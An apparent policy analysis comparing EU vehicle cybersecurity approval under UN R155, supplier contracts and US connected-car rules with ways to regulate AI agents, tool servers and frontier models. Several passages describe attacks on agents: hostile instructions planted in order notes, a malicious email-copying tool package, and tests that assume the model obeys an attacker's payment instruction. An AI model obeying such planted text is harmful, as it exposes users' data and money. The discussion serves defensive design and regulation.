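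R155 does not settle such disputes. It does not affect laws on authorized parties' access to a vehicle, its data and its functions (paragraph 1.2) or laws on physical and digital replacement parts (paragraph 1.3). It therefore neither creates a right of access for garages nor lets a carmaker override one they already have by law.

A rule that made host developers responsible for outside tools could start the same conflict. The developers would have good reasons to be strict, because most users cannot judge a server's safety and one refusal by a large host would protect all of that host's users. For similar reasons, Eriksson and colleagues wanted app stores to vet car apps.

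However, a host's developer may sell tools of its own, and it could use security reviews to delay competitors. Separate reviews by each host would also remove much of the advantage of a shared protocol, and small developers would suffer most. Users can change hosts more easily than they can replace a car, which should discourage the worst abuses, but a company that has built its daily work around one host may find it hard to leave.

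The Massachusetts compromise suggests that restricting the dangerous form of access, rather than the people who want it, could reduce the conflict. A host could let an unfamiliar tool connect but give it little data and check every recipient and account number before acting. Some review would still be necessary, because these checks do not reveal whether a tool is dishonest. The host's developer could publish the review criteria and apply them to its own tools. Lawmakers could not keep the process fair just by copying paragraph 1.2, because it only preserves rights that other laws grant. Tool developers have no right of access as specific as the one EU law gives garages.

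## Type approval: who must prove what before sale

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a public authority must certify how the company manages cyber risk and then approve the vehicle type. A host's developer, by contrast, can review tools by any standard it likes and drop the review when it becomes inconvenient.

### The company's certificate

The manufacturer first applies for a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS). It submits documents describing its processes and a signed declaration that it has installed and will maintain them. Under UNECE R155, the processes must cover a vehicle type's development, production and the period afterward, until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The authority checks how the company finds and rates risks, tests its vehicles and responds to attacks.

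Most vehicle rules require tests of the car itself, such as crashing it into a barrier. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes R155 as audit-based instead. The agency's assessors study the company's management system and interview the people involved, so their verdict depends partly on what the company shows and tells them.

The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time during that period, and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, the authority can also withdraw the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it.

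### One application for each vehicle type

Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain type approval, so it has to gather evidence from suppliers, such as the maker of the telematics unit, and take responsibility for the whole vehicle.

In the application, the manufacturer identifies the systems and external interfaces that matter for cybersecurity. It also reports the risk assessment results, the protection against each risk and the tests of those protections. For a remote unlock command, the manufacturer would have to describe the telematics unit and its link to the back-end, explain how it rated the threat of a stranger sending the command, and document what would stop that stranger.

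The manufacturer and its suppliers must provide enough information for the checks, even if that includes trade secrets, and the authority keeps it confidential. The manufacturer can hold some of the material itself if assessors can inspect it, but must keep it for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

The assessors first check the documents to confirm that the manufacturer has managed the risks from suppliers, built protections into the design, and given the vehicle ways to detect attacks and log data for later investigation. Then the authority, or a testing organization that works for it, tests a vehicle to see whether the protections exist as described. The testers can work alone or with the manufacturer. They test only a sample of the protections, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment.

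Testers use the manufacturer's own risk assessment to choose their sample, so they are less likely to examine a threat that the manufacturer underrated. R155 allows them to look beyond the threats rated high, but how far they do so depends on their skill and time.

### Refusal and withdrawal

Under R155, an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not protect proportionately against identified risks or did not test enough before applying. It must also refuse if it has too little information to judge, so the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. R155 sets no deadline after which a manufacturer can sell a car without the authority's decision.

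The authority reports its decisions, including refusals, to the other countries that apply R155, so a manufacturer cannot hide a refusal by applying in another country. When the authority approves a vehicle type, it has 14 days to upload the approval and the supporting documents, in English, to a UNECE database.

An approval has no fixed term. The authority can withdraw it if the manufacturer breaks the rules or if sample vehicles fail, and it normally checks each factory's controls every three years. The manufacturer must report later changes that affect cybersecurity. R155 contains no procedure for recalling cars already on the road. In the EU, the power to order recalls comes from the general law on vehicle approval.

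### Models that left the European market

The clearest effect of R155 so far is that carmakers stopped selling some older models in Europe. In December 2023, Porsche said it would withdraw the petrol version of its Macan SUV from the EU because converting it to meet the new rules would cost too much, according to CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). It planned to end sales in the spring so that buyers could receive and register the last cars before the July deadline.

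The petrol 718 Boxster and Cayman followed. DispatchLIVE's *End of the road for the petrol Porsche 718 and Macan* (2024) explains that Porsche would have had to redevelop the cars' electrical architecture. Porsche had meant to sell the petrol models alongside their electric successors for a while. Hogg's *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (2024) also lists Volkswagen's small Up, which had been on sale for 12 years, and its Transporter T6.1 van.

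R155 made some allowance for older designs. For types approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have followed a certified CSMS during development only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. If a listed protection was technically infeasible, the manufacturer could also use another suitable one instead. Porsche still decided conversion was too expensive.

The carmakers withdrew these models because of the cost of compliance, so the withdrawals are not evidence that the cars were easy to hack. Porsche kept selling petrol versions of the 718 in North America. Hogg suggests that the loss of older European models could help Chinese carmakers such as BYD. A strict rule can favor companies with newer designs even where the older products have caused no known harm.

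Basu and Staron sorted the flaws they counted by the part of the vehicle affected, not by whether the vehicle had R155 approval, so their counts can't show whether approved cars suffer fewer attacks. The counts also end in September 2024, two months after the rule became compulsory for all new cars in the EU.

A convincing study of whether R155 prevents attacks would compare approved and unapproved cars of similar age and connectivity. It would also have to account for the monitoring that R155 requires, since a company that looks for attacks will find more of them. Manufacturers must report new attacks to the authorities at least once a year, which provides some of the necessary data. The withdrawn models are evidence that R155 changes what carmakers sell, which is much easier to observe than whether it prevents attacks.

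### One certificate, two authorities

Because R155 leaves each authority to decide what is proportionate, two competent authorities could judge the same car differently. Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals, so a lenient authority could allow a poorly protected car to be sold in many of them.

To prevent this, an authority must upload its methods and minimum standards to the UNECE database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If they cannot settle a disagreement, UNECE's working party on automated and connected vehicles agrees on a common interpretation, which all of them must follow.

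The separate certificate complicates matters because one country's authority can issue it and another's can approve the car. In November 2022, France's *UN R155* (2022) proposed official guidance explaining that authorities could recognize each other's certificates. In March 2026, Germany reported a case in which splitting the work had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules. Such problems could arise if the authority that approves the car has never questioned the people who run the company's processes, or if the authority that did question them doesn't hear about later problems with the car.

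A proposal to prevent such splits followed in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), it would require an authority to refuse approval unless that authority had issued the company's certificate itself. The same rule would apply to the certificate for managing software updates under R156. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the United Kingdom presented the plan to the working party in September.

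Industry groups for carmakers, parts suppliers, and builders of vehicle bodies and trailers oppose the proposal. OICA, CLCCR, and CLEPA's *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) argues that a company would need several certificates for the same management system, and that the legal consequences would be unclear if someone challenged one of them. The groups would instead let authorities agree to use each other's certificates and record that agreement in the approval documents.

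An alternative text would let the approving authority refuse a car if it had too little information about the CSMS, and would require the manufacturer's later reports to include every authority involved. This seems to address much of Germany's complaint without duplicate audits. But two authorities could still reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and only the British plan would prevent that for a given car.

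### Self-certification in the United States

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, American carmakers certify that each of their vehicles meets federal safety standards, and they do not need approval before sale. NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale. None of the standards sets general cybersecurity requirements, so a carmaker can ignore NHTSA's cybersecurity best practices and still truthfully certify its cars.

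NHTSA's main power applies after vehicles are sold. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge, and the agency can order a recall if the manufacturer resists. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles under this system. A leak of owners' location histories might not lead to a recall, because it threatens their privacy more than their safety on the road. R155, by contrast, lists unauthorized access to owners' private information among the threats a manufacturer must consider.

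The American system lets a carmaker keep selling an older model without paying for a new electrical architecture. It also leaves the first owners exposed until someone discovers a flaw and the company repairs it. General Motors took nearly five years to repair one such flaw. Type approval might not have caught it, because assessors test a sample of a car's protections, while researchers can spend months on a single attack.

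### What would count as one type of agent

An authority that wanted to approve AI agents would first have to decide what it was approving. EU law does not clearly settle this. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not define "agent" and regulates AI systems regardless of their architecture.

R155's definition of a vehicle type suggests a possible approach. Two agents could count as the same type if they shared four things:

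- the model, including its version
- the host application and the controls it enforces, such as confirmation before a payment
- the permissions, including limits such as the largest payment allowed
- the classes of tool that the agent can use

Four classes of tools would cover most of the dangers described so far: those that read private data, those that bring in text from strangers, those that send data out, and those that take actions that are hard to undo. A tool can belong to more than one class. An ordinary mail tool belongs to at least the first three, since it reads private messages, including some from strangers, and sends new ones.

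Grouping tools into classes would keep the number of types manageable. A user can choose from 20 tools in more than a million ways (2²⁰), while four classes allow only 16 combinations (2⁴).

The applicant would be the host's developer, which would gather evidence from the model's developer, as a carmaker does from the supplier of a telematics unit. This is how the definition would apply to the agent that reads an office manager's mail and pays invoices:

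| Change | New type? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user switches to another mail service | No | The classes and permissions stay the same |
| The user removes the payment tool | No | The approval already covers everything the agent can still do |
| The user adds a payment tool to an agent that only handled mail | Yes | The agent can now do something hard to undo |
| The payment limit rises from $500 to $50,000 | Yes | The agent can cause a much larger loss |
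| The host stops asking for confirmation | Yes | A control has disappeared |
| The host gets a new color scheme | No | No control has changed |
| A new version of the model replaces the old one | Usually | The model may respond differently to hostile text |

Changing the model is the hardest case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a request similar to one that Sonnet 4 had obeyed, so a new version can matter as much as a new tool. But this change made the agent safer, and an authority that took six months to approve it would have kept users on the less safe model.

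Carmakers face a similar question when another company alters an approved vehicle, for example by turning a van into an ambulance. In 2025, experts from Japan and the United Kingdom held workshops on approving vehicles built in several stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025). Under draft guidance from July 2026, an altered vehicle needs a new approval unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original one remains valid, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The manufacturer would have to describe the added components and how they connect to the original vehicle.

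A bank that buys a general-purpose host and connects it to its own payment system is in much the same position as the company that converts the van. The host's developer cannot foresee every such connection, so it would make sense for the bank to apply for the new approval. OICA, CLCCR, and CLEPA's *UN R155* (2026), the industry groups' comments on the vehicle guidance, adds that the second company need not use the same authority as the first. A similar rule for agents would be convenient for the bank, but the bank's authority would need access to the evidence behind the original approval.

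Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal obligations depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, which is a reason to doubt any definition based on architecture. The same model, host and tools could sort invoices in one office and rank job applicants in another. Permissions and tool classes capture most of what an attacker could do with an agent, so they may be enough for a security approval. An approval that also covered discrimination would have to include the agent's intended use.

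### Why agents are harder to approve

A car leaves the factory with known interfaces, even if the owner later plugs something unexpected into one of them. But an agent's user can add a tool at any time, and a tool's server can change what it offers while the agent is running. If an authority approved only the tools it had seen, the approval would be out of date almost immediately. If it approved classes of tools instead, someone would have to put each new tool in the right class. The tool's developer is a poor choice for this, because a dishonest developer could label a payment tool "read-only".

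Testing is also less conclusive for an unpredictable model than for a car's gateway, which should block a forbidden command every time. Suppose testers repeat one attack *n* times and the model always refuses. To be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below *p*, they need enough refusals to satisfy

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show an attack success rate below 1 percent, testers need 299 refusals in a row, and to show a rate below 0.1 percent they need 2,995. These numbers also hold only if the attacker uses the same wording as the testers, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

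Models and hosts also change more often than car types. Volkswagen sold the Up for 12 years, but AI developers release updates several times a year. Suppose a host offers five models, each updated four times a year, and has its own major release every month. If each change created a new type, the developer would need 32 approvals a year for one product.

Even with slower releases, there might not be enough people to do the work. R155 requires authorities to have staff who understand both cybersecurity and automotive risk assessment. An authority for agents would need a similar mix of skills, and it could not examine every tool. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry. If each took one working week to check, checking them all once would occupy about 470 assessors for a year.

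The rule for what happens when assessors fall behind matters as much as the number of assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework whose central requirement was that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluate the most advanced AI models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. R155 avoids this problem by making the manufacturer wait for approval, but a similar rule for agents could delay security improvements along with other changes.

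### Approving companies and classes of tool

R155 certifies a carmaker's processes as well as approving its cars, which offers one way to handle frequent releases. An authority could likewise certify a host's developer after examining how it tests new models, assigns tools to classes and cuts off tools that turn out to be malicious. The developer could then release updates without seeking approval for each one, as long as they stayed within limits set by the product's approval.

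Good processes can still produce a bad product, so the authority would also need to test the agent. It could make the tests more reliable by assuming that the model will obey an attacker, so testers would not have to guess every wording that might fool it. They would tell the model to pay an account that the user never approved, then check whether the host blocked the payment. Software outside the model, like that in FIDES and ROPE, should give the same result every time.

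This approach would also reduce the number of new approvals. If the host's controls held even when the model followed an attacker's instructions, replacing the model would not have to create a new type. The authority would need to examine the new model only if the approval relied on the model to refuse something, as it might for harms that the host cannot block, such as a false summary of an email.

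Approving classes of tool would work best if the host enforced the limits of each class. A tool that the host never allows to read private data cannot leak that data, even if its label is wrong. The host could treat an unfamiliar tool as belonging to all four classes, and apply the strictest controls, until someone had examined it. These controls might annoy users, but they would give developers a reason to submit their tools for review.

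Approving a class of tools would not show that a particular tool does only what it advertises. The malicious postmark-mcp package would have passed as an email tool, because sending email was its advertised purpose. Official approval could also make users less careful, since they would trust a government mark more than the marketplace badges that TrendAI found to be a poor guide to security.

Process certificates also suit large companies better than small ones. An audit requires written procedures and staff whom assessors can interview, which a volunteer project like OpenClaw may not have. An authority could exempt hosts that only allow tools whose effects can be reversed, or accept simpler evidence for them. Exempting developers merely for being small would be riskier, because a payment agent from a small developer can do as much damage as one from a large company.

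### The AI Act's check before sale

The EU's AI Act requires a check before sale, called a conformity assessment, but only for high-risk AI systems. The provider must show that its system meets requirements that include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed these duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
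|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by listed EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Like a CSMS, this standard concerns how a company works. The unfinished standards included the one on cybersecurity, which would deal more directly with the product.

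For most of the uses listed in the AI Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Only biometric systems on that list currently involve outside assessors, which the act calls notified bodies. In this respect the act is closer to American self-certification than to R155, although it sets binding cybersecurity requirements, which the American vehicle standards lack.

For AI built into products, other EU laws determine whether an outside body must take part in the assessment. Bodies that already assess those products may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply, so some of them may need a separate designation for AI just as demand for assessments increases.

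The closest parallel to a public approval authority is the European Commission's role for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises these systems, and the Commission will assess them before sale if they are high-risk and the law requires an outside assessment. This could include a host and model from the same developer.

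These rules will probably not cover an agent that only pays invoices, even though an attacker could steal far more through it than through one that screens job applications. The 2026 amendments also clarify that AI intended only for user assistance, convenience or automation does not count as performing a safety function.

The AI Act is also more lenient than R155 toward older products. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same "type and model" without a new assessment while the design stays unchanged. R155 gave carmakers no such lasting exemption, which is why the petrol Macan was withdrawn from sale in the EU. A significant design change ends the AI Act's exemption, so many agent developers would lose it quickly because they change their products often. But the rule also gives them a reason to describe large changes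 as small ones or to delay useful redesigns.

After the first assessment, a "substantial modification" requires a new one, unless the provider planned for the change and the original assessment covered it. This exception could allow the kind of limits described above, within which a developer can update an agent freely, but the provider would have to know when the agent had moved outside them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. They recommend that providers begin by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A host's developer could list these for tools it chose, but would struggle to do so for tools that users add later.

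### Proposals to test frontier models

In the United States, lawmakers and AI companies are debating outside tests for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and company plans.

One of the most detailed company proposals came in November from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

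*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that, under the first principle, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would then test the models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other major national security risks. The government could block a release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

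This would bring frontier models closer to R155 than to American car regulation, because a public authority could refuse approval before release. It would go further than R155 in one way, since R155 does not stop a carmaker from building a prototype and driving it on its own test track. Evaluators with access much like an employee's would also see more of a company's daily work than an assessor who interviews staff for a certificate.

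The law would govern Amodei's own company and also restrain its rivals. Stanton quotes the essay's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei also argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. Companies would then still have a reason to fix dangers that the official tests had missed.

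Someone would still have to run the tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure that they have funding and access to models. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that a government team might be faster because there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors would also have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among licensed ones. Vehicle authorities share their methods and approvals to limit similar differences in strictness, and they are still arguing over who should issue which certificate.

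Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any new regulation.

Even if Congress adopted all five principles, they would apply only to the model and its developer, as if a vehicle authority tested the engine but not the whole car. A small company could still connect an approved model to a mailbox and a bank account through a host that nobody had examined.

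## Suppliers bound by contract

R155 places its duties on the vehicle manufacturer alone, so the manufacturer passes them on to suppliers through purchase contracts. A company that deploys an AI agent could do the same with the developers it pays for tools, if they agree.

### From the carmaker to its suppliers

Under paragraph 7.2.2.5 of R155, a manufacturer must show how its CSMS will manage its dependence on contracted suppliers, service providers and its own sub-organizations. Paragraph 7.3.2 also requires the manufacturer to identify and manage the supplier-related risks of the vehicle type it wants approved. The authority then checks documents, under paragraph 5.1.1(a), to see whether the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain. On UNECE's application form, the manufacturer also describes how it took the supply chain into account.

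A company that makes telematics units holds no approval that could be withdrawn under these paragraphs, but the carmaker can require evidence about the unit as a condition of purchase.

Italy's transport ministry published its audit criteria in July 2022, drawing on UNECE's interpretation of R155. Auditors give each requirement 0, 1 or 2 points, and a company fails if it gets a single 0. They should treat the supplier requirement as unfulfilled if the relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements, so a carmaker could presumably lose its certificate for this omission alone. The criteria also cover cloud companies and mobile carriers, which would include Sprint, whose network let strangers reach the Jeep.

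A carmaker can use its supplier contracts as evidence. It can also show that a supplier holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security, or TISAX, the car industry's own scheme. These certificates are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover how a company protects its information, not whether the telematics units it makes reject forged commands.

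The duty is harder to enforce further down the supply chain. A carmaker can require its direct suppliers (Tier 1) to impose the same terms on their own suppliers (Tier 2). According to the Italian criteria, binding requirements are difficult to pass on beyond Tier 2. If BMW bought its telematics units from Peiker Acustic and Peiker bought the modem processors from Qualcomm, a firm that wrote code for Qualcomm would be in Tier 3.

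The Vehicle Certification Agency warns suppliers that security requirements may differ between manufacturers, so a company that sells the same unit to five carmakers may have to prove the unit's security in five different ways.

### The interface agreement

Clause 7 of *ISO/SAE 21434* (2021) covers security work that a customer and a supplier divide between them. The customer first evaluates whether a candidate supplier can do the work. It then includes its security requirements in the request for quotation, and the two companies sign a cybersecurity interface agreement.

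Wilson (2022), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, describes how the driverless-car developer Motional prepares these agreements. The standard requires them to include:

- contacts at both companies
- the security activities, and who is responsible for each
- any changes to the standard's usual activities
- the documents that the work must produce
- the information that the companies will share
- milestones
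- the period that the agreement covers

Motional judges a candidate supplier's technical capability separately from the maturity of its processes. A supplier can fail this evaluation and still get the contract, because carmakers choose parts mainly for their function. Wilson suggests teaching the supplier, finding a third party to help it, or paying for the missing work. Each remedy costs the customer money, which the buyer of an inexpensive software tool may not want to spend.

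The German car industry association's model agreement, VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), marks which company produces each of the standard's documents, and which approves it, supports the work or only receives information. For example, the carmaker is responsible for the risk assessment, while the supplier checks the part about its own component against a generic assessment. To protect its trade secrets, the supplier hands over a short version of many documents and shows the full one on site.

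Handling vulnerabilities requires more cooperation. The model agreement makes both companies responsible for choosing sources to monitor and for analyzing flaws, and they must agree on how much information should trigger a response. According to Medam, the interface agreement is the only way ISO/SAE 21434 defines for exchanging vulnerability information. Companies can share it in other ways under their own rules, but a supplier without an agreement has no duty under the standard to tell a carmaker anything.

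The agreement must also state when the supplier's security support ends. Otherwise a carmaker could be left responsible for a telematics unit that nobody will repair.

Interface agreements suit parts that a supplier develops for a particular customer. The chipmaker NXP argues that they add little for most semiconductors, which companies design for many uses without knowing which products will contain them. NXP would have less paperwork if carmakers accepted this argument, but it has a point, because a supplier and a customer cannot divide up work that the supplier has already finished. The customer still takes on the part's risks. Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*, an engineering handbook, advises companies to show that the finished product meets the standard, however mature the part's own security is.

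Most agent tools resemble the generic chip because their developers wrote them for any host that supports MCP. An agreement about a tool would therefore mostly cover what happens after the customer connects it.

### What a list of components leaves out

A customer can also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software components in a product. When researchers publish a flaw in a library, the customer can search its SBOMs instead of writing to every supplier.

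This works only if the list goes deep enough. Suppose a tool uses ten libraries, each of those uses ten others, and each of those uses ten more, with no overlap. The tool then depends on 1,110 libraries (10 + 100 + 1,000). A list of only the libraries its developer chose directly would name ten. A customer who searched it for a flaw in one of the other 1,100 would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the tool was safe.

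From 11 December 2027, the CRA will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, but it only has to list top-level dependencies. Medam points out that manufacturers also don't have to give the SBOM to customers, and that units sold before that date need one only if someone substantially modifies them later. R155, the vehicle regulation, does not mention SBOMs. In both fields, a customer who wants a complete list has to negotiate for it.

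Even a complete list of a product's libraries can mislead, since the product may never run the vulnerable part of a library. A list also would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the line that copied users' emails was in the package's own code. For a remote tool server, a list goes out of date quickly because the operator can replace a library overnight.

### Excluding suppliers by origin

Under the Italian criteria, carmakers should consider a supplier's nationality along with its partnerships, competitors and subcontractors. The United States has made nationality decisive for some parts. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that bans certain connected-car technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.

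The rule applies to passenger vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. It covers the equipment and software that connect a car to outside networks, including the telematics unit, as well as software for automated driving.

| Banned if linked to China or Russia | From |
|---|---|
| Connectivity and automated-driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Connected cars from manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
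| Connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year |

Carmakers and hardware importers must submit declarations that their products comply and keep the supporting records for ten years. To sign a declaration, a carmaker has to ask its suppliers who wrote their code, so the rule also affects suppliers that the government does not deal with directly. The department's first draft would have required a bill of materials with every declaration, but the final rule lets companies support their declarations in other ways.

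The software ban now applies to new models and has affected an American company. Ford asked the department for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026) explains that the Nautilus has software installed in China.

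Congress may soon go further and ban the sale, manufacture and import of Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. Members of both parties announced an agreement on the bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, on December 2, 2026. The House is due to vote in the week of December 7, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority there, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the latest House text adds Iran and North Korea to the list of countries. The text keeps 2027 as the starting year for vehicles and software, and 2030 for hardware.

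Supporters of the curbs on Chinese vehicles want to protect manufacturing jobs and drivers' data, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). Only the data argument concerns security, and it has some merit. A supplier cannot keep a promise of confidentiality if its government can order it to hand over data or install a hostile update, and testing before sale would not reveal a later order. Excluding such a supplier protects drivers in a way that no interface agreement can.

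Critics object to the bill's breadth. In July, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that it would need substantial revision to become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reported the same month that the bill's proposed ownership thresholds could affect carmakers based outside China.

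A rule about origin also doesn't protect against careless suppliers from acceptable countries. Strangers could unlock cars through the systems of Sirius XM (American), Subaru (Japanese) and Kia (South Korean). Excluding suppliers by origin can supplement security requirements, but a carmaker that relied on it alone would still be open to these attacks.

The approach would be difficult to copy for agents because the developers of many tool servers are hard to identify, let alone place in a country. The vehicle rule also exempts most open-source software, and a similar exemption for agents would leave many tool servers uncovered.

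### A contract for a customer-records connector

Suppose a furniture retailer deploys an agent to answer questions about orders. The retailer keeps its 200,000 customer records with an online records service. It pays a small software company for a connector, a tool server that lets the agent look up customers. The software company holds a token for the retailer's account with the records service.

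The draft below adapts the vehicle industry's interface agreement to this case. The figures are illustrative.

| Term | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The connector can read names, orders and delivery dates for up to 500 customers a day. It cannot change records or see payment details. The records service enforces these limits. |
| Changes | The developer gives 30 days' notice of a new tool, a changed tool description or a new subcontractor. It can release urgent security fixes at once if it tells the retailer the same day. |
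| Vulnerabilities | The developer reports any flaw or break-in that could expose the retailer's data within 24 hours of learning of it. This includes flaws in libraries, and the developer supplies a full SBOM with each release. |
| Logs | The developer records the time, token and customer for every lookup, keeps the logs for a year and hands them over within two days of a request. |
| Token revocation | The retailer can revoke the token itself at any time. The developer must revoke it within an hour of discovering a theft. |
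| End date | The token expires with the contract. The developer fixes security flaws until then, deletes its copies of the data within 30 days and confirms this in writing. |

A theft like the one at Drift would be much less harmful under these terms. A thief who used the stolen token for ten days could read at most 5,000 records, or 2.5 percent of the total. The limit works only if the records service counts the lookups. If the connector counted them, a thief could avoid the limit by using the token to query the records service directly.

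The contract would protect the retailer less against a dishonest developer. The publisher of postmark-mcp is unlikely to have given 30 days' notice of the line that stole emails. The retailer could sue afterward, if it could find the developer and the developer could pay damages. The lookup limit and the expiring token would work in the meantime because neither depends on the developer's honesty.

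If a flaw were in a library deep inside the connector, the developer might not notice it for months, and the 24-hour deadline wouldn't start until it did. The retailer could search the full SBOM for the library, but a furniture company may have nobody to do this. It might have to pay a security firm to watch for newly published flaws in the listed libraries.

A customer could type hostile instructions into the delivery notes of an order, and the connector could pass them to the agent. The notice terms would not help with this, but the agreement could at least settle who has to deal with it, as the German model does for vehicles. The developer could label the text as untrusted, and the retailer could make sure its agent has no tool for sending out other customers' data.

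These cases suggest putting the most effort into terms that the retailer or the records service can enforce with software. The other terms still have some value, because honest developers also make mistakes, and a log promised in the contract may be the only way to learn which customers a thief looked up.

### Getting a supplier to sign

A carmaker that orders a million telematics units can demand documents, visit the supplier and switch to another supplier, but the furniture retailer pays a monthly fee and will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

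The developer has practical reasons to refuse individual contracts. If it had 5,000 customers and spent two days answering each one's security questions, the work would take 10,000 days, or about a year for 45 people. A small company charging typical subscription prices could not afford this.

In April 2025, the head of security at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published an open letter urging software suppliers to put security ahead of new features. He also criticized the way online services connect directly to their customers' internal systems. The public appeal suggests that even a buyer this large doesn't fully control its suppliers' terms.

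There is little published evidence on which terms companies obtain for agent connectors, but some laws now require terms that a customer might not get by negotiating. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to have contracts that oblige technology suppliers to help during security incidents and to return the customer's data when the contract ends. For critical functions, the contracts must also oblige suppliers to allow audits and to give notice of developments that could seriously affect the service.

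This works much like R155. The bank has the legal duty, and a supplier that refuses the terms loses the bank's business. A small bank can therefore ask for the same basic provisions as a large one, but it may still have trouble getting a supplier to honor them.

Article 25 of the AI Act is closer to the connector example. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. An agent that answers questions about furniture orders would probably not be high-risk, so the retailer could not rely on this article.

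The developer of the host application could negotiate on the retailer's behalf. It could publish one standard agreement and list only connectors whose developers had signed it, which would spare both sides thousands of separate negotiations. The developer of a large host has roughly the bargaining power of a carmaker, though it also earns more when it lists more tools.

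## Products connected without a contract

A carmaker can write security duties into its contract with the supplier of its telematics units. But it has no contract with the company whose tracker an owner buys online and wires into the car, even if the tracker can cut off the fuel. Developers of AI agent hosts face the same problem when users install tools from open registries, because they often have no agreement with a tool's author and may never have heard of the tool.

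### Where vehicle law ends

The CRA excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, which made R155 compulsory. That regulation applies to cars, vans, buses, trucks and trailers, and to the "systems, components and separate technical units" designed for them. A separate technical unit is a device, such as an alarm, that an authority can approve apart from any vehicle. The regulation does not mention "parts and equipment", a wider legal category that includes goods an owner adds to a car. Medam takes this omission literally, and on that reading a dongle or tracker made for cars is equipment unless a specific vehicle rule regulates it, so the CRA may apply to it.

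The European Commission's CRA guidance of July 2026 applies a different test, based on whether a part is designed exclusively for vehicles and how the company sells it. The CRA covers a part that also suits other products and is sold in ordinary shops, whatever use the packaging states, but not a part made only for vehicles. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

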